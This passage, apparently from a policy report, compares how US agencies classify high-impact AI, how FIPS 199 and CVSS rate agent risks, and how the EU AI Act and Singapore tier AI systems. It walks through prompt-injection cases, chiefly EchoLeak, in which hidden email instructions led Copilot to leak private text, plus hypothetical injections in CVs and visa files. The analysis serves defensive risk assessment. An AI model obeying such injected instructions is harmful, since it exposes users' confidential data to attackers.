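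Even the final figures are not directly comparable. NASA's list grew from 18 uses to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had begun to include research and development but had made no major change in how it used AI. Leaving NASA out raises the 2025 share to 13.9%, so this reporting change accounts for about two-fifths of the fall. The Commerce Department's published list had no high-impact category.

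The test also changed, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes that "principal basis" was already in the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI. In 2024, agencies had to report details of rights- or safety-impacting uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026). An AI-generated summary that sways an official might significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it.

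Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years by agency and name. Of the 207 with a rights or safety label in 2024, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not, so most officials reached the same answer under both policies. Eight unlabeled uses also became high-impact, which brought the total to 183, a 12% drop. Agencies downgraded more than half of the 32 because, they said, the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the downgrades were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including one that helps FBI field offices sort threats.

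Matching by name misses tools that agencies renamed. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed a tool to review reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which to handle first. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* describes a very similar tool, listed under a new name in 2025, that extracts information and checks whether the forms are complete. HHS no longer mentions prioritising and says the tool is not high-impact. That classification is reasonable if HHS removed the ranking function, but much less so if it only shortened the description.

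### Changes around the April deadline

Vought's 3 April 2026 deadline for putting the safeguards in place gave agencies a reason to review their labels. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done.

In April, the Energy Department changed the label on two Microsoft products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The products were Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant for office software, and Copilot Studio, which people use to build their own agents. They had been the department's two deployed high-impact uses. The department did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

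The new label is probably right for an assistant that polishes memos. It is harder to assess for Copilot Studio, because employees could use it to build an agent that answers questions about parking or one that screens requests for laboratory access. Neither label indicates what an attacker could do with the product. OMB asks agencies to describe each system's outputs and say whether it involves personal information, but its form has no question about what the system can read, change or send. If an Oak Ridge assistant can search a scientist's mailbox and send messages, it has the permissions that make prompt injection dangerous, whichever label it has.

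The Environmental Protection Agency made the same change to an AI-powered records management system. The Labor Department, which had not shown risk levels in its previous inventory, labelled just one use high-impact, a tool that removes personal information. If the tool misses a name and the agency relies on it when releasing a document, somebody's private information becomes public. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) identified no high-impact uses.

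Other agencies kept the high-impact label and reported on their compliance. VA completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, where the requirements don't apply. NASA told FedScoop that its single high-impact use had proper guardrails, although its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete.

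The Energy Department also granted a waiver at Los Alamos National Laboratory for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned, although it had labelled the tool not high-impact, which meant no waiver was needed. This looks more like confusion about the rules than an attempt to avoid work, because an agency trying only to avoid work would be unlikely to fill in the safeguards section for an exempt tool.

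Missing information also makes compliance hard to judge. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some required information, counting answers that said a safeguard was still in progress. This is more useful than the figure AI Analytics emphasises, that agencies left each safeguard field blank for about 71% of high-impact uses. The AI Analytics figure overstates the problem because OMB requires those answers only for fully deployed uses.

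### The same tool with different labels

Government Executive found 102 uses running on some version of Copilot but did not say how many were high-impact, so its count can't show whether other agencies would agree with Oak Ridge's first answer or its second. Even a complete breakdown would be misleading, because agencies report some uses in bulk. An agency that uses Copilot only for first drafts might not list it individually, while one that considers its Copilot high-impact must. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory*, for example, has a separate spreadsheet for common uses, with estimated licence numbers.

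Brookings found that two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, but only one called it high-impact. PATTERN predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has helped determine who is eligible for early release. The offices might have used its scores for different purposes, for example one to decide on releases and the other to plan courses for prisoners. If both used the scores for release decisions, one of the labels was wrong.

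Homeland Security's components also read the rule differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did not count uses as high-impact if their output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) labelled uses high-impact even when it noted that their output was not the "sole basis". CBP's reading is closer to Vought's wording, "a principal basis". Brookings cautions that different security considerations may explain some of the variation.

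HHS and VA also seem to have applied the definition inconsistently with each other. HHS planned to have generative AI make "the first cut at scoring" scholarship essays but did not list this even as a presumed high-impact use, while VA labelled a tool for summarising clinical data high-impact. Both tools would prepare material for a person to consider, and a score seems at least as likely as a summary to determine the result.

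### Who makes the decision

Agencies had to publish compliance plans explaining how they would apply Vought's memorandum. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* located about 20 of them in autumn 2025. Most agencies put their chief AI officer in charge of tracking high-impact uses, but the people and procedures supporting that officer vary:

- Energy has a working group from across the department, which wrote a checklist for deciding whether a use is high-impact.
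- Transportation has a review committee that advises its chief data and AI officer on effects on safety and rights, and a mandatory system that records each determination.
- Labor uses an impact assessment form, which it reviews on an ongoing basis.
- The General Services Administration has an AI safety team that reviews possible high-impact uses.

Langevin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, worries that agencies with less money and expertise will apply weaker safeguards. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, for example, was still developing its procedure. Some chief AI officers have dedicated staff, while others do the job alongside unrelated duties. A year after Vought's memorandum, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) concluded that agencies had made "progress on paper" but had gaps in practice. It blamed unclear requirements as well as limited resources.

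More staff and better forms would help officials collect the facts, but officials would still have to interpret "principal basis". The Department of Energy had a working group and a checklist, and still gave the Oak Ridge products two different labels. The second label may have been a sensible correction, but other agencies cannot learn much from it without a published explanation.

### Later changes and an audit

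Homeland Security revised its inventory in July, three months after the deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that CBP had stopped labelling a mobile identity tool for travellers as high-impact. CBP gave no reason and removed the information it had published about the tool's safeguards.

The department did explain why it downgraded another tool, the Consular Consolidated Database. Immigration officers use the database, which includes facial recognition, to look for fraud when screening visa applications. According to the department, the tool works as an advanced search and is not a principal basis for any decision. That may be true if officers inspect the records themselves, but a false facial match could still determine which records they see. The Transportation Security Administration made one change in the other direction,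 raising a screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact.

An agency can also avoid the safeguards by changing a tool's stage of development. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status and deleted its safeguard information, although the department says the reader became operational in September 2025. ICE also revealed that a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews had been in use since June 2025, though the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

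In September, SBA managers disputed the inspector general's view that a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans met OMB's definition of high-impact, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract for the pilot with the data analysis company Palantir. The agency had left the pilot out of its inventory and had no process for identifying high-impact uses.

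The inspector general and the managers applied the same definition to the same system and reached opposite conclusions. The inspector general has the better case if investigators open cases because of the flags, and Vought lists fraud detection in government services among the uses presumed to be high-impact. The managers have an argument if investigators use the flags only to sort files they would examine anyway. The SBA accepted the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

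### What explains the differences

Different missions explain much of the gap between VA and NASA, but less of the gap between VA and HHS. VA should have more high-impact uses than HHS because it runs hospitals, whereas HHS mainly funds, regulates and studies health care. But Brookings counted 89 HHS uses that support health and medical services, and HHS labelled only two of its uses high-impact, both of which check people's identities. HHS also ruled out 13 uses that were presumed high-impact, whereas agencies across the government labelled about four uses high-impact for every one they ruled out.

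Different uses of one product could explain PATTERN's two labels and might explain why agencies labeled Copilot differently. They explain the change at Oak Ridge less well, unless the laboratory also changed how its staff used the products. The inventory's short descriptions are usually too vague to show whether differences in use explain the labels.

ICE's and CBP's own notes show different readings of "principal basis". The problem predates Vought's memorandum. Just Security, a law and policy journal, criticised Homeland Security for deciding under the previous policy that some tools were not rights-impacting because a person reviewed their output.

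Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process. Officials would probably agree more often under her test. It would also cover many more tools, including one that only finds an applicant's file, so agencies would need another way to exclude trivial uses.

The hardest explanation to test is that agencies were trying to avoid the safeguards. Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, questions whether HHS's reading of the definition is faithful or "opportunistic", and notes that its justifications are only two sentences long. The timing of the April changes fits his suspicion. Energy removed the label from deployed uses, which had to meet the deadline, while more than two dozen other uses kept it in OMB's file. But a conscientious official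 with limited time would also have checked the deployed uses first. The public data show which labels changed and sometimes the stated reason, but not whether a change was self-serving or an honest correction.

An agency could measure disagreement more directly by asking two officials to classify the same sample of uses without seeing each other's answers, much as Yan's labellers did with software tools. Both would need a full account of how staff use the output. If they still disagreed, the definition would probably be the cause.

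Such a test would also have to check whether people review the output as carefully as the agency claims. In October, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" because of staff and contract cuts. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Under Kupor's reading of the definition, less human review could make more of the department's AI high-impact.

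## Security impact levels and vulnerability scores

Organisations graded security harm for years before the US government defined high-impact AI. US agencies rate their information systems as low, moderate or high impact under FIPS 199, a 2004 standard. Software companies and public databases score individual flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Both schemes predate language model agents, but many security teams already use them and may turn to them when deciding what an agent should be allowed to do.

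### Three levels of impact

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, set out the levels in *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004). Federal agencies must use the standard, and NIST invites state governments and companies that run critical infrastructure to consider it.

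An agency rates three kinds of loss separately. Information loses confidentiality when someone sees it without authorisation, and integrity when someone improperly changes or destroys it. It loses availability when people cannot get it when they need it. Each loss receives one of three levels:

| Level | Overall effect | The organisation's work | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Continues, but noticeably less effectively | Minor |
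| Moderate | Serious | Continues, but much less effectively | Significant, without deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | At least one main function stops | Severe, including deaths or life-threatening injuries |

Impact levels include harm to individuals, even when the organisation loses nothing. They describe only consequences, and NIST explains that agencies combine them with information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk. Rating consequences separately suits prompt injection, because its likelihood is hard to estimate.

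The line between moderate and high is fairly clear when lives are at stake. Financial losses are harder to rate because NIST calls them minor, significant or major without giving amounts. A $1 million loss might be minor for Veterans Affairs and major for a small commission. Clayton State University found the three kinds of loss logical and easy to apply, but complained that the impact definitions did "not scale well to a University environment" and wrote its own. Its staff may now agree more often, but a "high" rating there no longer means the same as it does at a federal agency.

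NIST reduces disagreement among federal reviewers with a separate catalogue, Special Publication 800-60, which suggests a starting level for many kinds of government information. Reviewers can still adjust the level to fit their agency.

### Rating an agent

In a 2025 concept paper, NIST gave the example of an AI agent that acts as an office assistant and creates calendar entries, according to ExecutiveGov. Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits adopts such an agent and also lets it search staff email, which includes medical letters from claimants. FIPS 199 has a notation for recording the ratings, in which SC stands for security category:

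SC = {(confidentiality, *level*), (integrity, *level*), (availability, *level*)}

A reviewer first rates each type of information the agent handles. These ratings would be reasonable:

SC calendar entries = {(confidentiality, low), (integrity, low), (availability, low)}

SC medical letters = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

The system takes the highest level in each position:

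SC agent = {(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}

The whole system takes the highest of those three levels, which security specialists call the high-water mark, so this agent is a moderate-impact system.

Suppose the agent can also search a folder with the addresses of claimants who are hiding from violent former partners. A leak could get someone killed, so the folder's confidentiality level is high. The whole system becomes high-impact, even if it holds only 30 of these addresses and millions of routine messages. If the agency blocks the agent from that folder, the system's level returns to moderate.

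Blocking the agent from sending messages would not lower its confidentiality level in the same way, because that level depends on how much harm disclosure would do, however the information gets out. Two agents that can search the same folder therefore receive the same confidentiality level, even if only one can email the addresses to a stranger. FIPS 199 helps an agency decide which information an agent should not see, but it is less useful for deciding which tools to remove.

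The result also depends on where the reviewer draws the system's boundary. One reviewer might treat the agent as part of the agency's email system and give it that system's level. Another might treat it as a separate system and rate only the information it can open. If the agent could open only calendars, the first reviewer could call it high-impact and the second low-impact, even if they agreed on how harmful any leak would be.

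A high rating requires the agency to start from a longer list of security controls but does not prohibit anything, so the agency could give an AI agent access to the addresses and still comply.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for agents

NIST has been adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI since 2025. It calls each adapted set an overlay and plans separate overlays for several uses, including single agents and groups of agents working together. In January, NIST (2026) outlined the first overlay, for predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes from past data.

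In that outline, NIST assumes throughout the series that AI systems have a moderate FIPS 199 level and that the organisation has already applied the matching controls. The assumption would therefore cover agents too, unless NIST changes it. NIST asked for comments and intends to revisit it. The assumption is a convenient starting point for writing guidance, but it does not establish that agents are moderate-impact. The benefits agency's agent would exceed the moderate level once it could open the folder of addresses.

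One of the outline's two examples is a tool that scans résumés, predicts which candidates will succeed and automates the first round of screening. NIST assumes the system is moderate-impact for security purposes, whereas Vought's memorandum presumes that AI used in hiring is high-impact. Both can be right because the federal government uses "impact" in two senses. The FIPS 199 level reflects the harm if someone steals, alters or blocks the information, while Vought's label reflects how the tool's output affects applicants, even when nobody attacks it.

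The draft controls include least privilege and measures to prevent data theft, which would also help with an email agent. But NIST plans to release the agent overlay last. It aimed to publish drafts of the overview and the first overlay by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. On 20 October 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still had the January outline and listed no draft for agents. The latest change was a new name for the project, following September's executive order on "Super Intelligence".

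In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. NIST built the January outline by matching attacks from the 2025 edition to security controls, so the new edition will probably inform the agent overlay. It could help agencies choose defences, but they would still need to decide how much harm is acceptable. NIST also does not require anyone to use the finished overlays.

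### How CVSS scores a flaw

CVSS rates individual flaws, not whole systems. A reported flaw usually receives a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and the software's maker or a public database rates it on a set of metrics. A formula turns those ratings into a base score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above count as critical.

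EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a useful test because it is a well-known prompt injection flaw with two official scores. The company Aim Security discovered it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's email and files to answer questions. An attacker could send the user an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions could make it leak private text through the web address of an image. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and said nobody had exploited it in the wild.

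Microsoft published its score on 11 June 2025. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, added its own on 10 July. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both:

| Metric | What it measures | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Where the attacker can strike from | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Whether success needs special conditions | Low | Low |
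| Privileges required | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | None |
| User interaction | Whether another person must take part | None | None |
| Scope | Whether harm spreads beyond the flawed component's own security boundary | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Loss of secrecy | High | High |
| Integrity | Improper changes to data | Low | None |
| Availability | Loss of access or service | None | None |
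| **Base score** | | **9.3, critical** | **7.5, high** |

The first four metrics describe how easy the attack is. CVSS version 3.1 gives each rating a fixed value and multiplies them:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Microsoft and the NVD agree on this part. The impact calculation starts by combining the three losses, where a high loss is worth 0.56, a low loss 0.22 and no loss 0:

*L* = 1 − (1 − confidentiality)(1 − integrity)(1 − availability)

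For the NVD, *L* is 0.56. When scope is unchanged, the formula multiplies *L* by 6.42, which gives an impact of 3.60. Adding this to the first result gives 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft's low integrity rating raises *L* to 0.657. A changed scope also brings in a different formula:

7.52 × (*L* − 0.029) − 3.25 × (*L* − 0.02)<sup>15</sup> = 4.72

Adding 3.89 and multiplying by 1.08, another consequence of changed scope, gives 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

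The whole difference therefore comes from the scope and integrity ratings. Changing only the scope raises the NVD's 7.5 to 8.6, and changing only the integrity rating raises it to 8.2, so Microsoft's flaw is critical only when both change.

A reviewer could score the scope as changed because a flaw in Copilot exposed information held in other services, such as email. Another could score it as unchanged because Copilot already had permission to read that information, so the harm stayed within its existing access. This is much the same boundary problem as in FIPS 199, since reviewers have to decide whether an assistant and the mailbox it searches are one system or two. Reviewers could also disagree about integrity, because some might count the attacker's control over Copilot's answer as a small improper change and others might object that the attacker altered no stored data.

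Even the metrics on which Microsoft and the NVD agree are open to argument. EchoLeak is called a zero-click flaw because the user does not have to click a link, but the user does have to ask Copilot something. A strict reviewer might say that this requires user interaction. Another might rate the complexity as high, because an attacker cannot control which emails Copilot retrieves or be sure that the model will obey. Either change on its own would take Microsoft's score below the critical range:

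| Change to Microsoft's ratings | Base score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3, critical |
| Integrity: none | 8.6, high |
| Scope: unchanged | 8.2, high |
| User interaction: required | 8.2, high |
| Attack complexity: high | 7.5, high |

An organisation can also adjust a base score to reflect how much it values confidentiality. Based on the NVD's ratings, EchoLeak scores 5.7 for a customer with little need for confidentiality and 9.3 for one with a great need. That 3.6-point range is twice the gap between Microsoft's score and the NVD's. This is sensible because a law firm's correspondence is more sensitive than a school newsletter. An organisation that has rated its information under FIPS 199 could use those levels to make the adjustment.

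### How often people agree

According to the CVSS documentation, scoring is "intended to be agnostic to the individual and their organization". Wunder and colleagues tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023). They reviewed earlier research and consulted three experienced evaluators to find vulnerabilities and metrics that might cause problems, then surveyed 196 people who use CVSS professionally.

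The participants rated attack vector, user interaction and scope inconsistently, even for common vulnerabilities such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in a web page that another person visits. Its scope may have been hard to rate because, as with EchoLeak, a flaw in one component can cause harm in another. Participants also disagreed about minor weaknesses, such as a server revealing which software it runs, and some questioned whether CVSS was suitable for rating them at all.

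In a follow-up survey of 59 participants, 68% gave the same vulnerabilities a different severity rating than they had before. Differences in training or employer cannot easily explain this, because the researchers compared people with their own earlier answers.

The survey may overstate disagreement in published scores. Participants reported that an evaluation usually involves about ten evaluators, and discussion could remove some of the differences, although an assessment takes only about five minutes on average. The 2023 study covered conventional software flaws. Prompt injection might produce more disagreement, because the attack sometimes fails by chance and works through a component that already has wide access.

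CVSS version 4.0, published in 2023, replaced scope with separate ratings for harm to the flawed system and harm to other systems. A reviewer can now record the exposed mailbox directly instead of deciding whether scope has changed. The new version also distinguishes between a user who takes part unknowingly and one who must do something specific, such as dismissing a warning. That should make it easier to classify someone who only asks Copilot a question. But reviewers still have to decide where one system ends and the next begins. Also, both of EchoLeak's published scores use the older version, 3.1.

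Ratings can also change on a simpler scale. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rates a flaw's technical impact as partial or total, depending on how much control or information the attacker gains. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a history of changes to the EchoLeak entry, shows that CISA chose "partial" on 11 June. GCVE's copy of the entry lists "total", in a decision dated 14 June. New information could have justified the second reviewer's different rating.

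### Vendors' labels and OWASP's score for agents

Software companies also assign their own severity labels, which need not match CVSS, and published CVSS scores for the same flaw can differ. Microsoft rated another flaw in Copilot's business chat, CVE-2025-53774, as critical. The security research company STAR Labs gives it a CVSS score of 7.5 (high) in *CVE-2025-53774* (2025). Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it 6.5 (medium) in its own *CVE-2025-53774* (2025).

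The two scores, 7.5 and 6.5, probably differ because the same leak was rated in two ways. The 7.5 comes from a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity. STAR Labs also shows a breakdown that rates both losses as low, which gives 6.5 under the CVSS formula. Microsoft decides its label separately, so the label does not show which set of ratings is right.

OWASP designed its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) with agents in mind. It combines a CVSS score with ratings of features that could make a flaw more damaging, including the agent's autonomy, its use of tools and whether it keeps memory between sessions. The same flaw can therefore score higher in an agent that acts alone than in a chatbot that only displays text.

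That brings the score closer to the concerns behind excessive agency, but it also gives reviewers more to disagree about. They could reasonably rate an agent that books meetings freely but asks before paying for anything as either partly or highly autonomous. A single score can also obscure the most important permission, since an agent with one catastrophic tool could score lower than an agent with many harmless features.

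### Repairing a flaw or restricting an agent

CVSS scores are most useful for deciding which flaws to fix first when time is limited. A team that can install only five updates this week has good reason to look first at those for flaws scored 9.3. Even if another reviewer would have scored one of those flaws 8.6, the difference does little harm as long as the team eventually installs all the updates.

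Customers often have no patch to install for a flaw in an AI assistant. Microsoft, for example, runs Copilot on its own servers and fixed the EchoLeak flaw there. In *CVE-2026-42824*, its notice of a later Copilot flaw, Microsoft says that the flaw has "already been fully mitigated", that users need take no action, and that it published the notice for transparency. In such cases, the vulnerability score may affect how much customers trust the product, but they cannot use it to decide what to repair first.

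"Fully mitigated" also refers to one flaw, not to prompt injection in general. In October 2025, four months after EchoLeak, Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw that also scored 9.3. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows that Microsoft gave it the same rating on every metric and described it in similar terms, as a command injection that could disclose information. The brief description does not establish that hidden text in an email caused it, but the June fix had not ended the danger of such leaks from Copilot.

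CVSS also lets companies lower a score once a fix is available. The October flaw's score falls from 9.3 to 8.1 because Microsoft had fixed it and nobody had demonstrated working attack code. The lower score is reasonable for setting repair priorities, but it could mislead someone deciding what Copilot should be able to read. The fix closed one way of stealing the mailbox but did not limit what another successful injection could take.

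Scores are also published too late for that decision. In May 2025, Copilot contained the EchoLeak flaw, but the flaw had no public score. A law firm could still have seen that Copilot read mail from strangers and could search confidential files. Some injections may never receive a score. If an owner gives an agent an email tool and the agent uses it to send a file to an attacker, there may be no specific defect to report, because every component worked as designed.

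Past scores can still provide evidence about the worst case. Microsoft and the NVD disagreed about whether EchoLeak was critical, but both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. For the law firm, that agreement matters more than the 1.8-point difference between their scores. The agreement also supports David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use whatever the model can reach.

FIPS 199 is a better basis for a restriction, because an agency can rate its information before anyone finds a flaw. The agency could combine the ratings with Meta's three properties and rule that an agent that reads outside text and can send data out may not open information rated high for confidentiality. Two reviewers would probably reach the same verdict, since the rating is already on record and an engineer can test what the agent can do. They could still disagree about the rating itself. One might rate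 the claimants' medical letters moderate, which would let the agent search them, while another might rate them high because a leak could drive a vulnerable claimant to suicide.

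## Risk tiers in the EU AI Act and Singapore's agent framework

FIPS 199 grades information systems by the harm a security failure could cause. The European Union's AI Act mostly sorts AI systems by their intended purpose, while Singapore's framework for agents starts from properties such as what an agent can read and whether anyone can undo its actions. An office agent with wide permissions can fall outside the EU's high-risk tier and still have almost all of Singapore's risk factors.

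### What the EU bans

The AI Act has four levels of risk. It bans some practices, imposes detailed requirements on high-risk systems, requires transparency from others such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. None of them depends on an agent's permissions, so the Act does not ban an agent just because a prompt injection could make it wipe a hospital's records.

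The Act's newest ban depends partly on what a system can be made to do. From December 2026, it covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies it to systems intended for that purpose and to systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Providers must account for users who try to get around the safeguards. A similar rule could cover agents that attackers can foreseeably and repeatedly cause to leak files or send money, but the Act contains none.

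### A tier that follows the purpose

Under Article 6 of the Act, AI can fall into the high-risk tier in two ways. The first is by being part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as an AI-based safety component in a surgical robot. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only the specific uses listed within each area count, such as sorting CVs or scoring an individual's credit.

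The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply these rules but are not binding. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

Under the draft, reviewers determine a system's intended purpose from the instructions, advertising, contracts and technical documents of its provider, usually the company that developed it. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose, so the harm an attacker could do through prompt injection does not by itself put a system in the high-risk tier.

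A company might sell an office agent that can search every mailbox, send messages, delete files and pay invoices. If all the company's materials limit the agent to correspondence and bookkeeping and clearly exclude uses such as recruitment, the agent falls outside the high-risk tier. One injected email could still make it leak the customer's archive or pay a fraudster.

However, the provider's materials have to be consistent. An exclusion in the terms of service would not help if the advertising showed the agent ranking job applicants. If the materials present the agent as suitable for almost any task and don't exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk, especially when such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Reviewers could still disagree about vague advertising, since a promise to "help managers work through applications" might refer to job applications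 or to requests for annual leave.

A customer can also move a general-purpose tool into the high-risk tier. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation takes on a provider's obligations if it uses such a tool to build an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. Connecting the same tool to the company's bank account would not have that effect, because paying invoices is not an Annex III use.

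Under the draft, the European Commission would assess an agent made of several linked parts as a whole, so a provider could not avoid the high-risk tier by dividing a recruitment tool into modules that each do something minor. But the linked actions must together serve a high-risk purpose, and dangerous permissions alone are not enough.

A system's purpose can also keep it out of the high-risk tier when it is used in critical infrastructure. The EU amended the definition of a safety component this year because it found the old one unclear and potentially too broad. A safety function now means preventing or reducing risks to people or property, and excludes functions that serve only convenience, automation or better performance. The provider of an agent that adjusts a power station's output to save fuel could therefore argue that the agent is not a safety component, even if an attacker could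 use it to shut the station down.

### The exemption for uses without significant risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt an Annex III system that does not pose a significant risk of harm. The provider makes this assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities, and must show that the system is intended to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories
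- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

A system can't use the exemption if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

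The draft provides no separate test of how much harm a system could do, although the phrase "significant risk" sounds like a severity threshold. A system that meets one of the four conditions may qualify even if some risk remains. US officials can also remove a use from the high-impact category when it is presumed to belong there, but they are not limited to fixed grounds like these.

The European Commission gives the example of a tool that scans visa files, converts them to text and puts them in predefined folders. It could be exempt as long as it does not evaluate the documents or hide any of them. If it labelled documents "useful" or "less useful", it would lose the exemption, because the labels could affect the officer's decision.

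Prompt injection makes that distinction less reliable. Suppose a language model does the filing, and an applicant hides an instruction in a damaging document to file it under "translations". If the officer never opens that folder, the tool has affected the decision, but its intended task is still procedural, so it could remain exempt.

Human approval alone does not remove the high-risk label, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The EU's test is therefore easier to apply than the US one, under which a reviewer may have to determine how carefully officials read an AI tool's output. A person's role can matter to the exemption only as evidence that the system's task meets one of the four conditions.

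### The duty to resist manipulation

High-risk systems may go on the market, but they must meet security requirements. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model fail. The article does not name prompt injection, but this duty should cover hidden text in a CV that tells a screening tool to rank the applicant first.

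The office agent has no such duty under Article 15 if it falls outside the high-risk tier, though data protection law still applies. Even for high-risk systems, the measures only have to be appropriate to the circumstances and risks, so two auditors could disagree about how many test attacks a screening tool must resist.

A technical standard could reduce that disagreement. Data Protection Report notes that a draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has reached public consultation. Once the EU formally publishes such a standard, providers that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant requirements.

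The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI covered by product laws from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. It did so partly because the standards and the national bodies needed to assess compliance were not ready.

### How often reviewers could choose a tier

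Early evidence suggested that many systems would be hard to classify. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) compared 106 AI systems used in businesses with draft versions of the law. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but left the remaining 40% unclassified, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were in areas including critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

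Lawmakers have changed the text since then. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) now includes the same 106 systems among its 641. The institute cautions that the 2023 analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption, which could take some systems out of the high-risk tier.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a newer study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, assesses 628 German AI startups under the enacted law. The researchers used a language model to help classify 2,451 uses from public descriptions, then had legal experts review the results. They could not classify 69 startups (11%) because information was missing or the classification depended on how customers would use the product. Of the remaining 559 startups, 25.4% (142) had at least one high-risk use.

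The two studies used different samples and methods, so the drop from 40% to 11% doesn't prove that the law became clearer. The percentages also don't show whether a second reviewer would have chosen the same tiers. The newer study was finished before the Commission published its draft guidelines.

The researchers conclude that high-risk systems are more common among German startups than the Commission expected in 2021, when it estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would qualify. But they labelled a startup by its riskiest use, and the startups averaged about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and these were spread at random, the share of startups with at least one would be:

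1 − 0.93<sup>4</sup> ≈ 25%

The result is therefore compatible with the Commission's estimate.

Startups have a financial reason to prefer the lower risk tier when a system's classification is unclear. The appliedAI Institute for Europe quotes an estimate that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. Startups may also need help classifying their systems correctly, a task that *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes as complex and requiring legal, technical and subject expertise.

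### Singapore's risk factors

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), deals more directly with permissions. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement of 22 January, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance for organisations. IMDA released version 1.5 in May, after more than 60 companies had commented on the first version.

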